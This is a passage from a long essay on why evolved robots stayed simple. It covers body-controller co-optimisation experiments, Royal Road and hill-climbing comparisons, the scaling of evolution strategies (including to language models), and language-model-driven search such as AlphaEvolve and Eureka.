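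He gave the most space to the missing ingredient. In his example, programmers simulate elastic objects without knowing about mass. The objects fall correctly, and the programmers notice a problem only when two objects collide. The missing element in models of life could be "new stuff", an unknown physical property of living matter, or "new mathematics", an unknown way of describing what ordinary matter does. To illustrate the mathematical version, he imagined scientists who had never heard of computation trying to understand a computer. They would have to invent the concept first, although it would not contradict anything they already knew.

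Later progress in computer vision counts against part of this argument. Brooks suggested that an undiscovered principle might be needed before computers could recognise objects in general or understand facial expressions. He thought small changes, such as using five layers of artificial neurons instead of three, were unlikely to help. In 2012 a network with eight layers, trained on more than a million labelled photographs, easily won the main competition in object recognition, and larger networks have since become good at both tasks. Training methods also improved, but the main changes were more layers, more data and more computing power.

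No comparable advance has happened in artificial life, so Brooks could still be right about evolution. But his suggestion doesn't tell anyone what to look for, and slow progress fits his other three causes equally well. *Creativity in Evolution* offers a more testable version, in which the missing part is a richer environment with more ways to interact. Brooks kept to his view in a later short piece, *What is it that makes something alive?*, where he gave the absence of living machines as evidence that people do not understand what makes something alive. Even if he is right, a useful robot does not have to be alive, and the legged robots that engineers train in simulation work without any new theory of life.

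### Foundation models as judges of novelty

Lehman and Stanley noted that novelty search could continue forever in a maze, producing robots that stop in slightly different places, and that no human observer would find this interesting. The search therefore needs a way to judge which differences matter. Recent work uses foundation models, large neural networks trained on text or images from many sources, because they have learned a good deal about what people find different or interesting.

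A group that included Kenneth Stanley used this approach in a system called ASAL, published in the journal Artificial Life in 2025. An image model converts pictures of a simulation into lists of numbers, so that pictures with similar content get similar numbers. To find simulations that keep changing, the computer measures how much each new picture differs from the most similar earlier one, which is the novelty score with *k* equal to 1. The group applied this to 262,144 sets of rules for grids of cells that switch on and off. One of these sets, the Game of Life, which people had long admired for its variety, ranked in the top 5 per cent. This suggests the score agrees reasonably well with human judgement. But the score covers only a limited number of steps, and a simulation can look different without its contents becoming any more capable.

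OMNI-EPIC, presented in 2025 by a team that included two of the researchers behind the hexapod experiment, uses language models to propose tasks. One model writes the program for a new simulated environment, including the reward, and another evaluates whether the task is interestingly different from similar ones in an archive. The system then trains a simulated robot on the task by reinforcement learning. If the robot fails, the system can propose an easier version. This deals with both the bootstrap problem and the need for varied environments, without a person designing each step. In the longest demonstration, however, the team assumed that the robot would succeed at every task instead of training it, so the run showed a continuing supply of new tasks but not of new behaviour.

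An experiment from January 2026, Digital Red Queen, returned to the kind of world that had inspired Tierra. It used the game Core War, in which short programs try to disable each other in a shared memory. A language model rewrote the programs, and in each round it had to produce one that could beat all its predecessors. The goal therefore changed every round, and the programs did become better at fighting human-written opponents they had not met before. But over many rounds, programs from separate runs came to behave more and more alike.

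## Fourth explanation: body and controller hold each other back

Richer goals can only help if evolution keeps improving the body, and in many experiments the body stops changing soon after the run begins. In 2016 the roboticist Nick Cheney and three colleagues proposed that this happens because the controller becomes specialised to one body as it evolves. Almost any change to that body then makes the robot worse at first, and selection removes the new body before its controller has had time to adapt.

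### A walker with longer legs

Cheney and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary four-legged robot. Its controller contracts a muscle near the hip with just enough force to swing a leg forward and land the foot in front of the body. A mutation then lengthens the legs. Longer strides would make the robot faster, but the controller still applies the same force, which is now too weak to swing them. The robot can no longer walk properly, so it scores badly and drops out of the population.

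Suppose the original robot walks 10 metres, and the long-legged one walks 3 metres with the old controller but could walk 14 with a suitable one. If *F*(*b*, *c*) is the distance that body *b* covers with controller *c*, the potential of a body is:

*P*(*b*) = the highest value of *F*(*b*, *c*) over all controllers *c*

*Co-Design Gym* (Newatia, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2026) defines the quality of a body this way. An engineer would compare the new body's 14 with the old body's 10. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm compares 3 with 10, because it tests the new body only with its inherited controller.

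Changing the controller causes less trouble than changing the body. The body turns the controller's commands into movement, so a new body changes the effect of every command. A mutation in the controller changes some commands, but the body still responds to each command as before.

The body can stop evolving early in a run. In the first generations no controller works well, so a new body is at little disadvantage. Later, many generations of selection have tuned the best robots' controllers to their bodies, while a new body starts with a controller tuned for a different one. The body that happened to lead early on therefore tends to stay.

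### The 2016 freezing tests

Joachimczak, Suzuki and Arita had noticed this pattern in their simulated soft robots. In one run, the best body at generation 125 already looked much like the final one at generation 1,386, but its fitness was less than half as high. Most of the later improvement came from the controller.

Cheney, Bongard and colleagues measured the effect in *On the Difficulty of Co-Optimizing Morphology and Control in Evolved Virtual Creatures* (2016). They evolved soft robots on a 7 × 7 × 7 grid of voxels, each of which could be empty, passive tissue or muscle. The muscles swelled and shrank rhythmically, and the controller set the timing of each muscle and the overall frequency. Fitness was the distance travelled over flat ground. Each condition had 30 runs of 5,000 generations.

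In some runs, the team froze the body at a chosen generation and let only the controller keep evolving. Freezing the body at generation 25 or later made no significant difference to the final distance. When they froze the controller instead, the robots did significantly worse if it was frozen at generation 100 or earlier, but not at generation 250 or later. In ordinary runs, the last useful change to the body came at generation 558 on average, and the last useful change to the controller at generation 2,926.

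The early bodies were not the best available. Of the ten best runs, only the top two had bodies that changed noticeably after generation 1,000.

Perhaps almost any soft body can shuffle across flat ground, in which case freezing the body would do little harm. To test this, the team added a penalty for using many muscles, which gave specialised shapes an advantage. The last useful change to bodies still came much earlier, at generation 419, compared with 2,968 for controllers.

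Another test gave a less clear answer. When each muscle could have only two timings instead of any value on a continuous scale, the gap disappeared, and the last useful changes came at generations 665 and 795. Cheney and colleagues argued that choosing between two kinds of muscle is part of designing the body, so there was hardly any controller left to compare. A simpler explanation is that evolution can always adjust a continuous setting a little further, so small improvements to the controller may keep appearing long after useful changes to the body have run out.

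### Protecting new bodies

A stronger test is to give new bodies more time and see whether they turn out better. In a 2017 paper, Cheney and colleagues did this by recording each robot's "morphological age", the number of generations since its body last changed. Their algorithm removes a robot only if another one both travels further and has a more recently changed body.

Suppose a robot travels 20 voxel lengths and its body has not changed for 400 generations. Its long-legged child travels only 12, but the parent cannot displace it because the child competes only with robots whose bodies are at least as new as its own. If the child's descendants reach 21 after 60 generations of changes to the controller alone, they replace the parent's line because they travel farther and their body is newer. Cheney and colleagues call this an overtake. With this method, nobody has to decide in advance how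 long a controller needs to adapt.

The robots had up to 125 voxels. Half of all mutations changed the body and half the controller, and the team again made 30 runs of 5,000 generations for each condition. With protection, the average distance travelled by the best robots rose from 25.9 voxel lengths at generation 1,000 to 32.0 at the end. Without protection, it hardly improved after generation 1,000 and ended at 21.7. An average protected run had about 77 overtakes, compared with 1.4 in an unprotected run.

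Protection helped only when it gave controllers time to adjust to new bodies. To test whether it worked by keeping more variety in the population, the team ran the same method in reverse, protecting robots whose controllers had just changed while their bodies adapted. Those robots travelled 22.0, no significant improvement on 21.7, although new controllers overtook old ones about 75 times per run. This largely rules out variety or reduced competition as the explanation.

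The team then repeated the experiment with up to 1,000 voxels per robot. In such a large body a mutation may change only a few voxels, so they added a variant that reset a robot's age only if more than 20 per cent of its voxels changed. They also tried a harder experiment in which neural networks responded to sensors. The table gives mean distances in voxel lengths, taken from the version of the paper that Cheney and colleagues published in 2018, which has clearer figures. Distances are comparable only within a column.

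| What the algorithm protected | Up to 125 voxels | Up to 1,000 voxels | Neural network controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.7 | 32.6 | 13.9 |
| New controllers | 22.0 | 35.4 | 15.4 |
| New bodies | 32.0 | 43.3 | 17.2 |
| New bodies, large changes only | – | 60.7 | 31.3 |

So the effect was not limited to small robots or to controllers without sensors. The figure of 60.7 is probably somewhat too high, because the team chose the 20 per cent threshold after trying seven values. Its advantage over 43.3 also narrowly missed statistical significance. The experiments covered only soft robots and one task. Cheney and colleagues expected rigid robots to be harder to evolve, since adding a limb to one may also require new parts in the controller.

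### Lists of parts and pattern-producing networks

The way the genotype describes the body also affects how much a mutation disturbs the controller. A direct encoding lists the parts one by one. In *Understanding fitness landscapes in morpho-evolution via local optima networks* (2024), for example, the list gives each module's type, the module it is attached to, and the position of the joint. A generative encoding, such as Sims's graphs, instead holds rules for growing the body.

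The 2016 and 2017 experiments used a generative encoding called a compositional pattern-producing network. This small network takes the coordinates of each voxel and determines whether the voxel exists and whether it is muscle. Its units apply simple mathematical functions, which produce regular shapes. According to *Evolvability signatures of generative encodings* (2014), a bell-shaped function can create symmetry and a sine wave can create repetition.

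For example, suppose *x* runs from −3 to 3 across a grid of 7 × 7 × 7 voxels, and the rule fills every voxel where the absolute value of *x* is at least 2. This gives two matching slabs, each two voxels thick. If a mutation changes the 2 to a 3, both slabs become one voxel thick and 98 voxels disappear at once. A direct list would need 98 separate changes, and the robot would be lopsided after most of them.

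Generative encodings make coordinated changes possible, such as lengthening all four legs together, but larger changes are more likely to disrupt the controller. Cheney and colleagues reduced this problem by using a second pattern-producing network for the controller. This network could set the timing of any new muscle based on its position, whereas a list of timings would have no entry for a new muscle.

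Researchers had hoped that better encodings would make evolved robots more complex. In *Unshackling Evolution* (2013), Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues wrote that the field seemed to have hit a "complexity ceiling" and suggested two possible causes, rigid parts and encodings that were too regular to produce repeated parts with variations. A later review, *Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation* (2020), found growing evidence that pattern-producing networks and similar encodings outperform the alternatives. But in the 2016 and 2017 experiments, which combined soft materials with such networks, bodies still stopped changing early, so a better encoding was not enough.

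### A complete map of small robots

Cheney and colleagues had to infer a body's potential from what happened later in a run. Mertan and Cheney instead mapped it in advance for all 1,305,840 possible bodies in their three-by-three grid, evolving a controller for each body for 300 generations and recording the best score. They then tested three algorithms that evolved body and controller together, running each one 100 times for 10,000 generations, and compared the results with the map.

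Mertan and Cheney counted a body as near-optimal if it scored in the top 30 per cent of the range, and only 308 bodies did. MAP-Elites found a near-optimal body in 22 of 100 runs, an algorithm that shields young lines of descent in 17, and one that protects new bodies in 13. In 38 of the MAP-Elites runs, and more often with the other two algorithms, the final body was one voxel away from a better one.

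The map also shows that the space of bodies was not hard to search. When the algorithm took each body's score directly from the map, it consistently found near-optimal bodies with half the population and a tenth of the generations. This shortcut is not available in practice, because it requires training a controller for every body first. But the result is the clearest evidence that the search stopped because its estimates of the bodies' potential were wrong, not because there were no good bodies nearby. Mertan and Cheney (2024) had earlier found, in *Investigating Premature Convergence in Co-optimization of Morphology and Control*, that evolution did better when controllers stayed fixed.

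Good bodies were especially hard to recognise early on. Among the best bodies on the map, the ranking after a few generations of training did not correlate with the final ranking. Early selection between them was therefore close to random, and the winners then gained a lead as their controllers improved.

Protecting new bodies, which had worked well in 2017, did slightly worse here than the other two methods, although it produced the best robot. Mertan and Cheney suggest this may be because their version protected every change to the body, even of a single voxel. Whatever the reason, protection is a less general remedy than the 2017 results implied.

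Changing the body during a run can also help the controller. For two of the five best bodies, ten attempts to evolve a controller from scratch all did much worse than the controller that evolved as the body changed. Evolving with earlier bodies may have helped the controller get past a dead end. The evidence is tentative, because the successful controllers were picked from 300 runs with larger populations.

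### One controller for many bodies

The most direct remedy is to let each new body learn, as animals do, before judging it. Gupta et al. and Guo et al. both did this, but they had to put every body through a full course of training. Training one controller to operate many bodies takes less computation, because a mutated robot then works reasonably well immediately.

In *Accelerated co-design of robots through morphological pretraining*, Strgar and Kriegman (2025) trained such a controller on more than 10 million random soft bodies in simulation. Each body had up to 144 voxels held together by as many as 1,648 springs, and the controller set the length of every spring. The robots had to cross uneven ground towards a light. Training used gradients from the simulator instead of evolution and took 56 minutes on eight GPUs. Robots with new, random bodies then covered about 70 per cent of the distance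 to the light on average.

Strgar and Kriegman next evolved 8,192 bodies without changing the controller. Within 100 generations, or 17 minutes, the population reached nearly the best possible performance. Even crossover, which usually ruins robot bodies, often produced useful offspring.

But a shared controller creates a new bias, because selection favours the bodies it can control most easily. Slightly altered copies of these bodies gradually filled the population. When Strgar and Kriegman trained the shared controller and evolved the bodies together from scratch, the bodies became even more alike. Briefly retraining the controller on the current population each generation prevented this and increased variety.

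In *Shape Your Body*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) applied the idea to detailed models of real robots. They trained one controller on up to 50 two-, four- and six-legged robots with randomly altered bodies, together with a network that predicts how well the controller will do with a given body. Training takes seven to nine hours. The network then guides changes to hundreds of properties, such as masses, leg shapes and motor limits. Improving a new design this way takes one or two minutes.

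At first the search often chose bodies that performed terribly despite the network's high predicted scores, much as evolution exploits errors in a simulator. Bohlinger and Peters therefore penalised designs that strayed far from a reference robot. With training on all 50 robots, the method improved on the engineers' versions of a four-legged robot and a humanoid, though only in simulation. It also made many tall humanoids shorter and wider, which seemed to make them steadier but may also have made them more like the robots the controller handled best.

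### Faster robots or more complex ones

These remedies mostly produced better robots in less time. In the 2017 experiment, protected robots travelled further, but nobody measured whether their bodies were more complex. With up to 1,000 voxels and the 20 per cent threshold, the ten best runs all ended with the same body. This suggests that the search had escaped poor early designs, but also that the task had one good solution and did not reward further change.

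Strgar and Kriegman's robots have far more moving parts than Sims's creatures, but people set the size of the grid, and the random starting bodies came from the same grid. The robots move towards a light, a behaviour Sims had already evolved in 1994, though on simpler ground. Strgar and Kriegman write that three decades of research had brought "surprisingly little tangible progress" beyond Sims's work. Other projects limit complexity in advance. The program in *Lamarck's Revenge* (2023) stops adding parts once a robot has ten modules, and Bohlinger and Peters's method cannot add or remove joints.

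Newatia and colleagues' benchmark, from October 2026, shows that the problem is far from solved. Its tasks include designing robots to catch balls or clean solar panels and, outside robotics, designing and running a small power grid. They compared four methods of designing body and controller together on 35 tasks, with about four hours of computing per run, and no method was best overall. On 11 tasks, even the best method scored below 10 on a scale where 0 is random action and 100 is the theoretical or physical limit. When balls were thrown fast and flat, the best method completed only 16.6 per cent of catches.

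Training only a controller for the standard body beat all four joint-search methods on 9 of the 22 tasks compared. In principle, a joint search can always match that result, since it could keep the standard body and train the same controller. The joint searches lost because they spent part of their limited time on other bodies, and longer runs might reverse some of these results.

The interaction between body and controller is a well-supported reason why evolved bodies stopped improving, but it explains only part of why the field fell short. Gupta and colleagues trained a separate controller for each body, yet harder environments still did not make the bodies more complicated to control. The explanation also does not apply to robots whose bodies never changed, such as the e-puck swarms that failed outside simulation.

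## Fifth explanation: evolution was a poor search method

Even with a fixed body, an accurate simulator and a sensible goal, an evolutionary algorithm still has to find good designs through random changes. Some of the first evidence that it might do this badly came from inside the field. John Holland had pioneered genetic algorithms, which are evolutionary algorithms that typically store each candidate as a string of bits and rely heavily on crossover. In the early 1990s he, Mitchell and Forrest wrote in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms* that genetic algorithms played a major role in many artificial-life systems, but that researchers often had little detailed understanding of why the algorithms performed as they did.

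### Building blocks and the Royal Road

Holland had explained the method's power with the building-block hypothesis. A building block is a short piece of genotype that raises fitness wherever it occurs. One candidate may have a good piece at the start of its genotype and another a good piece at the end, and crossover can put both into one child. According to the hypothesis, a genetic algorithm works by finding many building blocks at once and combining them into larger ones. If so, it should beat any method that improves a single candidate step by step.

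In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest tested this on a Royal Road function, a problem designed to suit the genetic algorithm. Each candidate is a string of 64 bits, divided into eight blocks of eight. A block of all 1s adds 8 to the fitness, and any other block adds nothing. They compared the genetic algorithm with hill climbers, which keep only one string and change one bit at a time.

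| Method | Average evaluations to find the best string |
|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 61,334 |
| Hill climber that keeps any change that does not lower fitness | 6,179 |
| Two hill climbers that keep only improvements | not found within 256,000 |

Most single changes on this problem don't affect the score. A hill climber that accepts only improvements therefore gets stuck, while one that also accepts neutral changes keeps moving until it happens to complete a block.

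The genetic algorithm was slow partly because of hitchhiking. When one string completes a block, its copies spread quickly through the population and carry along the 0s in their other positions. Half-finished blocks in other strings disappear, so crossover has little left to combine.

Mitchell and colleagues also analysed an idealised genetic algorithm that saves every block the first time it appears. By their formula, it would need about 700 evaluations, roughly a ninth of the hill climber's total. Combining building blocks is therefore a good idea in principle, but the idealised algorithm has to be given the blocks in advance. The real algorithm was not given them, and it needed almost 90 times as many evaluations.

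They then designed a 128-bit problem with weaker rewards, so that successful strings would spread more slowly. The genetic algorithm reached the third of four levels faster than the hill climber and about twice as often, but neither completed the problem within a million evaluations. In *Fitness Landscapes*, Mitchell and Forrest concluded that the building-block hypothesis was not enough to predict which problems suit a genetic algorithm.

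### Lang's challenge to Koza

John Koza, who later forecast a growing flow of evolved inventions, had shown that genetic programming found small logic circuits more efficiently than generating and testing random programs. Lang (1995), in *Hill Climbing Beats Genetic Search on a Boolean Circuit Synthesis Problem*, found that hill climbing was more efficient still. His hill climber crossed the best program so far with completely random programs. Lang suggested that, at least on this task, pieces of successful programs might be no more useful in other programs than random pieces. If so, crossover is only a large mutation.

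At the conference, Koza handed out a 24-page reply, *A Response to the ML-95 paper* (1995). Other critics objected that Lang had drawn a broad conclusion from one small problem, circuits with three inputs.

In *Stochastic Hillclimbing as a Baseline Method for Evaluating Genetic Algorithms*, Juels and Wattenberg tested a hill climber on a harder problem of Koza's, in which a program receives eight data bits and a three-bit address and must output the data bit at that address. Koza's genetic programming needed an average of 46,667 evaluations to find a correct program, while their hill climber needed 19,235. But they also pointed out that their climber had no strict local optima to get stuck on because of the way it changed programs. The same is unlikely to be true of robots, since even the gaits that Mouret and colleagues mapped, which were defined by just two numbers, had several separate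 peaks in simulation.

On a second problem, scheduling jobs on machines, Juels and Wattenberg's hill climber did at least as well as a published genetic algorithm. A new genetic algorithm that used the hill climber's way of coding schedules then beat the hill climber, so the coding had mattered more than the choice between the two methods. O'Reilly (1995) found that simpler searches matched and sometimes beat genetic programming on a small set of problems, and that genetic programming worked better when hill climbing was added to it. Prügel-Bennett (2004), in *When A Genetic Algorithm Outperforms Hill-Climbing*, defended genetic algorithms with an artificial problem in which hurdles interrupt a steady rise in fitness.

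These experiments show that the field had overestimated crossover, but they do little to explain why evolved robots stayed simple. Many robot experiments, including Mertan and Cheney's, do not use crossover. A hill climber that tries random changes and keeps the good ones is also a very small evolutionary algorithm. Critics who blame the search method for simple robots therefore need evidence against random mutation.

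### Random changes in many dimensions

A mutation changes a design without information about which change would help. This matters little when there are few parameters, because a random step often points roughly the right way, but with many parameters it almost never does. If a controller has *d* parameters, a random mutation typically has only about 1/√*d* of its length in the direction that raises fitness fastest. For the 1,417-parameter controllers in Mertan and Cheney's experiments, that is less than 3 per cent. The rest of the mutation is irrelevant or harmful.

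The problem is easiest to calculate for evolution strategies, a family of evolutionary algorithms that dates from the 1960s. In the modern version, the computer keeps one parent with parameters θ and makes *n* copies. It adds random noise σ*ε*ᵢ to each copy, where *ε*ᵢ is a list of *d* independent numbers from a standard normal distribution and σ sets the size of the mutation. After scoring the copies, the computer estimates the gradient, the direction of steepest improvement:

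estimate = (1/*n*σ) × Σ [*R*(θ + σ*ε*ᵢ) − *R*(θ)] × *ε*ᵢ

Here *R* is the fitness. Subtracting the baseline *R*(θ) weights each mutation by how much better or worse it is than the parent. The computer then moves the parent a small distance in the estimated direction.

Suppose that fitness is linear, so that it rises at the same rate everywhere, and call the true gradient *g*. The difference in brackets is then σ times |*g*| times *u*, where *u* is the component of the mutation along the gradient. The contribution of a single test has two parts:

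- Along the gradient it is |*g*|*u*². The average of *u*² is 1, so the estimate is correct on average. Its variance is 2, which gives a squared error of 2|*g*|².
- In each of the other *d* − 1 directions the correct answer is zero, but the test contributes |*g*|*u* times another random number. This adds a squared error of |*g*|² per direction.

The total for one test is (*d* + 1)|*g*|². Averaging *n* independent tests divides it by *n*, so

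relative squared error = (*d* + 1)/*n*

*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) derives the larger part of this, (*d* − 1)/*n*, for a closely related method. The table applies the formula to systems of different sizes. The last column gives the typical length of the error as a multiple of the gradient's length.

| System | Parameters | Tests per update | Relative squared error | Length of error |
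|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gait and legs of the Oslo robot | 10 | 100 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Mertan and Cheney's controller | 1,417 | 100 | 14 | 3.8 |
| The same controller | 1,417 | 141,800 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| A language model | 7 billion | 30 | 233 million | about 15,000 |

Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, avoids this error. It applies the chain rule of calculus backwards from the output to compute the exact derivative for every parameter. This takes roughly as much computation as running the network twice more, however many parameters it has. An evolution strategy would need 141,800 tests to get within 10 per cent of the same answer for the small controller.

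A poor estimate of the gradient can still produce progress if the steps are small. On a simple fitness landscape that curves equally in every direction, matching one ideal step along the exact gradient takes about *n* + *d* + 1 tests, where *n* is the number of tests per update and *d* is the number of parameters. For the small controller with 100 tests per update, that is around 1,500 tests. The number of tests evolution needs therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

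Robots complicate the comparison, because a robot's score also depends on physics, and an ordinary simulator doesn't provide derivatives. Reinforcement learning gets around this by adding randomness to the robot's actions and then using backpropagation to make the successful actions more likely. Its gradient estimates are noisy too, but a robot with 12 motors has only 12 numbers to vary at each moment, however large its network is. This is one reason reinforcement learning could train large controllers once simulators could run thousands of robots in parallel.

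### A walking robot designed by gradient descent

In a 2023 paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, David Matthews and colleagues applied gradients to the body itself. The team included Josh Bongard and Sam Kriegman, who had both spent years evolving robots. Their simulator was differentiable, so a computer could calculate how a small change to any part of the body would affect the distance the robot traveled.

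The program started with a random block of soft material that had no legs and could not walk. After each simulated attempt, it used the gradient to change the block's outline, internal holes and muscle placement. After nine revisions, the robot had three legs and walked at half a body length per second. This took 26 seconds on a laptop. The team then cast the design in silicone rubber and pumped air in and out, and the physical robot walked too, though slowly.

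An evolutionary algorithm has to test many changed bodies to find out which changes help, whereas the gradient shows this for the whole body after one attempt. Matthews and colleagues contrasted their 26 seconds with the days of supercomputer time that evolution had needed to design robots that worked when built.

This is direct evidence that evolution was an inefficient way to design such robots. But the faster search still produced a simple machine that moved across a flat surface without sensing anything, as Golem's robots had done in 2000. The search method also can't explain the whole shortfall, because in Mertan and Cheney's experiments ordinary mutation and selection found nearly the best bodies once the algorithm had accurate scores.

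### Where evolution has an advantage

Evolution needs only a score for each design, so it can be used where gradients are unavailable or unhelpful. A choice between two and three legs has no ordinary derivative. When a foot hits the ground, the forces change so abruptly that a gradient can be enormous or point in a misleading direction. In 2022 Terry Suh and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed that, in such cases, gradients estimated from random trials can be better than those computed by a differentiable simulator.

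Evolutionary search is also easy to spread over many computers. In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used an evolution strategy to train neural networks for video games and simulated robots. Each computer tested its own mutations and sent the others only the scores, because they already had the random seeds needed to reconstruct the mutations. A simulated humanoid learned to walk in about ten minutes on 1,440 processor cores, compared with 11 hours on 18 cores. On the video games, the method needed three to ten times as much data as a standard form of reinforcement learning but finished sooner.

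These networks had far more parameters than the evolved controllers of the 1990s, which seems to conflict with the calculation above. Salimans and colleagues argued that the difficulty depends on a problem's effective dimension, which can be much lower than its number of parameters. For example, if an engineer splits each parameter of a controller in two and the controller uses only the sum of each pair, the number of parameters doubles but the problem is no harder.

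The same idea changes the estimate of how many tests evolution needs, because random movement in directions that do not affect fitness does not require extra tests. If fitness curves in only *k* directions and is flat in the rest, matching an exact step takes about *n* + *k* + 1 tests, even if *d* is in the billions.

### Evolving large language models

Large language models have provided an extreme test of this argument. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned already trained models with up to eight billion parameters on Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. They used only 30 mutated copies per update. Average accuracy across seven models rose from 8 per cent to 44 per cent. The best reinforcement learning method in the comparison reached 29 per cent with the same number of practice questions,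 although the team had tuned that method's settings separately for each model.

Countdown is a narrow task, but later work extended the method. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, made it up to a hundred times faster for large populations by building each mutation from two thin matrices instead of one full-sized one. Their method was competitive with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated that building mutations this way adds only 0.098 per cent to the sampling variance in a network layer 4,096 units wide. They also tested an improved version on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

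Dailey and colleagues studied how a population of 30 can work. They found that for most of a training run, all 30 mutated models did worse than their parent, yet the parent kept improving. The mutations are almost exactly the same length, so they all do about the same amount of general damage, and the differences between their scores still carry information about which directions are better. Averaging the mutations, weighted by score, cancels much of the random movement. With the team's settings, the parent moves only about an eleventh as far as each mutated copy did. Damage from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so the parent's is less than a hundredth of each copy's.

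This is quite different from breeding the fittest. When Dailey and colleagues instead moved the parent a short way towards the best of the 30 copies, it improved much less. Smaller mutations did produce some copies better than the parent, but training with them was slower because noise obscured the differences between scores.

Other results from 2026 suggest that the starting model matters more than the number of parameters. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared models of three sizes and found that the smallest, with half a billion parameters, needed the largest population. It got worse later in training with 8 or 16 copies but kept improving with 32 or 64. If the number of parameters were the main factor, the largest model should have needed the most copies. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces some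 failures with small populations to a simpler cause, the common practice of rescaling scores within each population. With two copies, rescaling always gives the better one +1 and the worse one −1, no matter how much their original scores differ.

Researchers still disagree about whether it is sensible to search all the parameters. *Hyper-ES* (2026) stresses that nearly all mutations of a billion-parameter model are almost at right angles to the useful direction, and that the useless movement can carry the model far from where it started. It recommends searching a much smaller space that contains directions relevant to the task.

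Training from scratch is much more demanding. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model that used only whole numbers, which makes backpropagation awkward. They tried populations of up to 1,048,576 and found that large ones were necessary. A model already trained on language with backpropagation can improve with 30 mutations at a time because it has already learned much of what it needs. Early evolutionary roboticists started with random networks, so the success of fine-tuning is weak evidence of what their methods could have achieved with more computing.

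### Language models that propose the mutations

A second line of work leaves the language model unchanged and uses it to write the mutations. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which evolves computer programs as follows:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores the results.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a parent from its database of earlier programs and shows it to a language model, together with other successful programs and their scores.
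3. The language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The scoring program runs the new version, and AlphaEvolve adds promising versions to the database. The database keeps a variety of good programs, using ideas from MAP-Elites.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than repeated use of Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in about 20 per cent.

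Most random changes to a program break it. In 1995 Peter Nordin and Wolfgang Banzhaf found that about three quarters of crossovers in one kind of genetic programming left the children less than half as fit as their parents. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human code, so its changes usually make sense and often use a known technique. The search therefore needs far fewer tests. DeepMind's 2023 system FunSearch, which used a weaker model, needed millions of proposals, while AlphaEvolve needed thousands. In September 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI reported that its system ShinkaEvolve had needed only about 150 programs to improve on the best known solution to a circle-packing problem.

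The evolutionary part matters as well. DeepMind tested versions of AlphaEvolve with pieces removed on two mathematical problems. Results got worse when the system kept returning to the original program instead of building on its discoveries, and when it used only a small language model. AlphaEvolve also needed scoring that was reliable and took little computation. A computer can check a matrix multiplication exactly, so there is no reality gap.

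Koza's forecast has held up best of the early ones, because AlphaEvolve has succeeded on the kinds of problem he thought most promising. But he expected progress to come from running genetic programming on faster computers, whereas the decisive improvement was generating mutations with a model trained on human work. This gives little support to the forecasts of Sims and the Sussex researchers, who had hoped to do without human knowledge.

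This approach has also helped robotics, though in a limited way. In 2023 a team led by researchers at Nvidia and the University of Pennsylvania introduced Eureka, in which the language model GPT-4 writes and revises reward functions for simulated robots. Each run tests 80 reward functions, in five rounds of 16, by training a controller with each. Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 tasks. Eureka used evolution only to choose the short program that defined the reward. Reinforcement learning trained the controllers, and people had designed all the robots' bodies.

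## Sixth explanation: the field rewarded demonstrations

Unlike the first five explanations, which are technical, the sixth concerns how researchers organised their work. A laboratory could publish a paper by evolving a robot that did something interesting, without showing that it outperformed other laboratories' robots or one that a person had programmed. The field could therefore continue for years without anyone having to notice that its robots had stopped improving.

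The 2015 review *Evolutionary Robotics* describes such proof-of-concept studies as common. It warns that obtaining a result once proves only that it is possible, and it asks for repeated runs, proper statistics and control experiments. Researchers in evolutionary computing, the wider study of evolutionary algorithms, already had standard test problems and broadly agreed on how to measure performance. Evolutionary roboticists used benchmarks less often, and the review leaves open whether they could or should do otherwise. Sharing a benchmark is harder in robotics because few laboratories own the same robot, whereas anyone can download a mathematical test problem. In their 2016 survey, Silva and colleagues also listed the lack of standard research practices among the field's unsolved problems.

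### The same few tasks

In *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (2008), Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis tried to cover most of the major work that involved physical robots. Their tables list 53 papers from 1994 to 2006, 37 of which they assign to four basic tasks. The table below sorts the papers by date and counts object pushing separately.

| Task | 1994–1999 | 2000–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic locomotion | 1 | 12 |
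| Moving around while avoiding obstacles | 9 | 6 |
| Reaching a place | 0 | 3 |
| Reaching a place while avoiding obstacles | 3 | 3 |
| Pushing an object | 3 | 3 |
| Anything else | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 20 | 33 |

The four basic tasks account for 65 per cent of the earlier papers and 73 per cent of the later ones. Some of the repetition is justified, because many of the later papers were about evolving gaits for legged robots. These robots typically have 12 to 20 joint movements to coordinate, while a wheeled robot has two motors and moves as soon as they turn. But the most complex behaviours did not become more complex. According to Nelson and colleagues, these combined three or four simpler abilities, such as finding a peg, picking it up and carrying it to a drop-off point. They name four papers at that level, published between 1997 and 2006.

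Researchers did make another kind of progress by putting less of the solution into the fitness function. Floreano and Mondada's fitness function for the Khepera had come close to describing the behaviour they wanted. In 2001 Frank Hoffmann and Juan Zagal Montealegre scored a Lego robot only by the distance it travelled, and it learned to get round a circuit with small obstacles along the walls. The survey lists ten papers under this kind of score, which measures only the outcome, and all of them date from 2000 or later.

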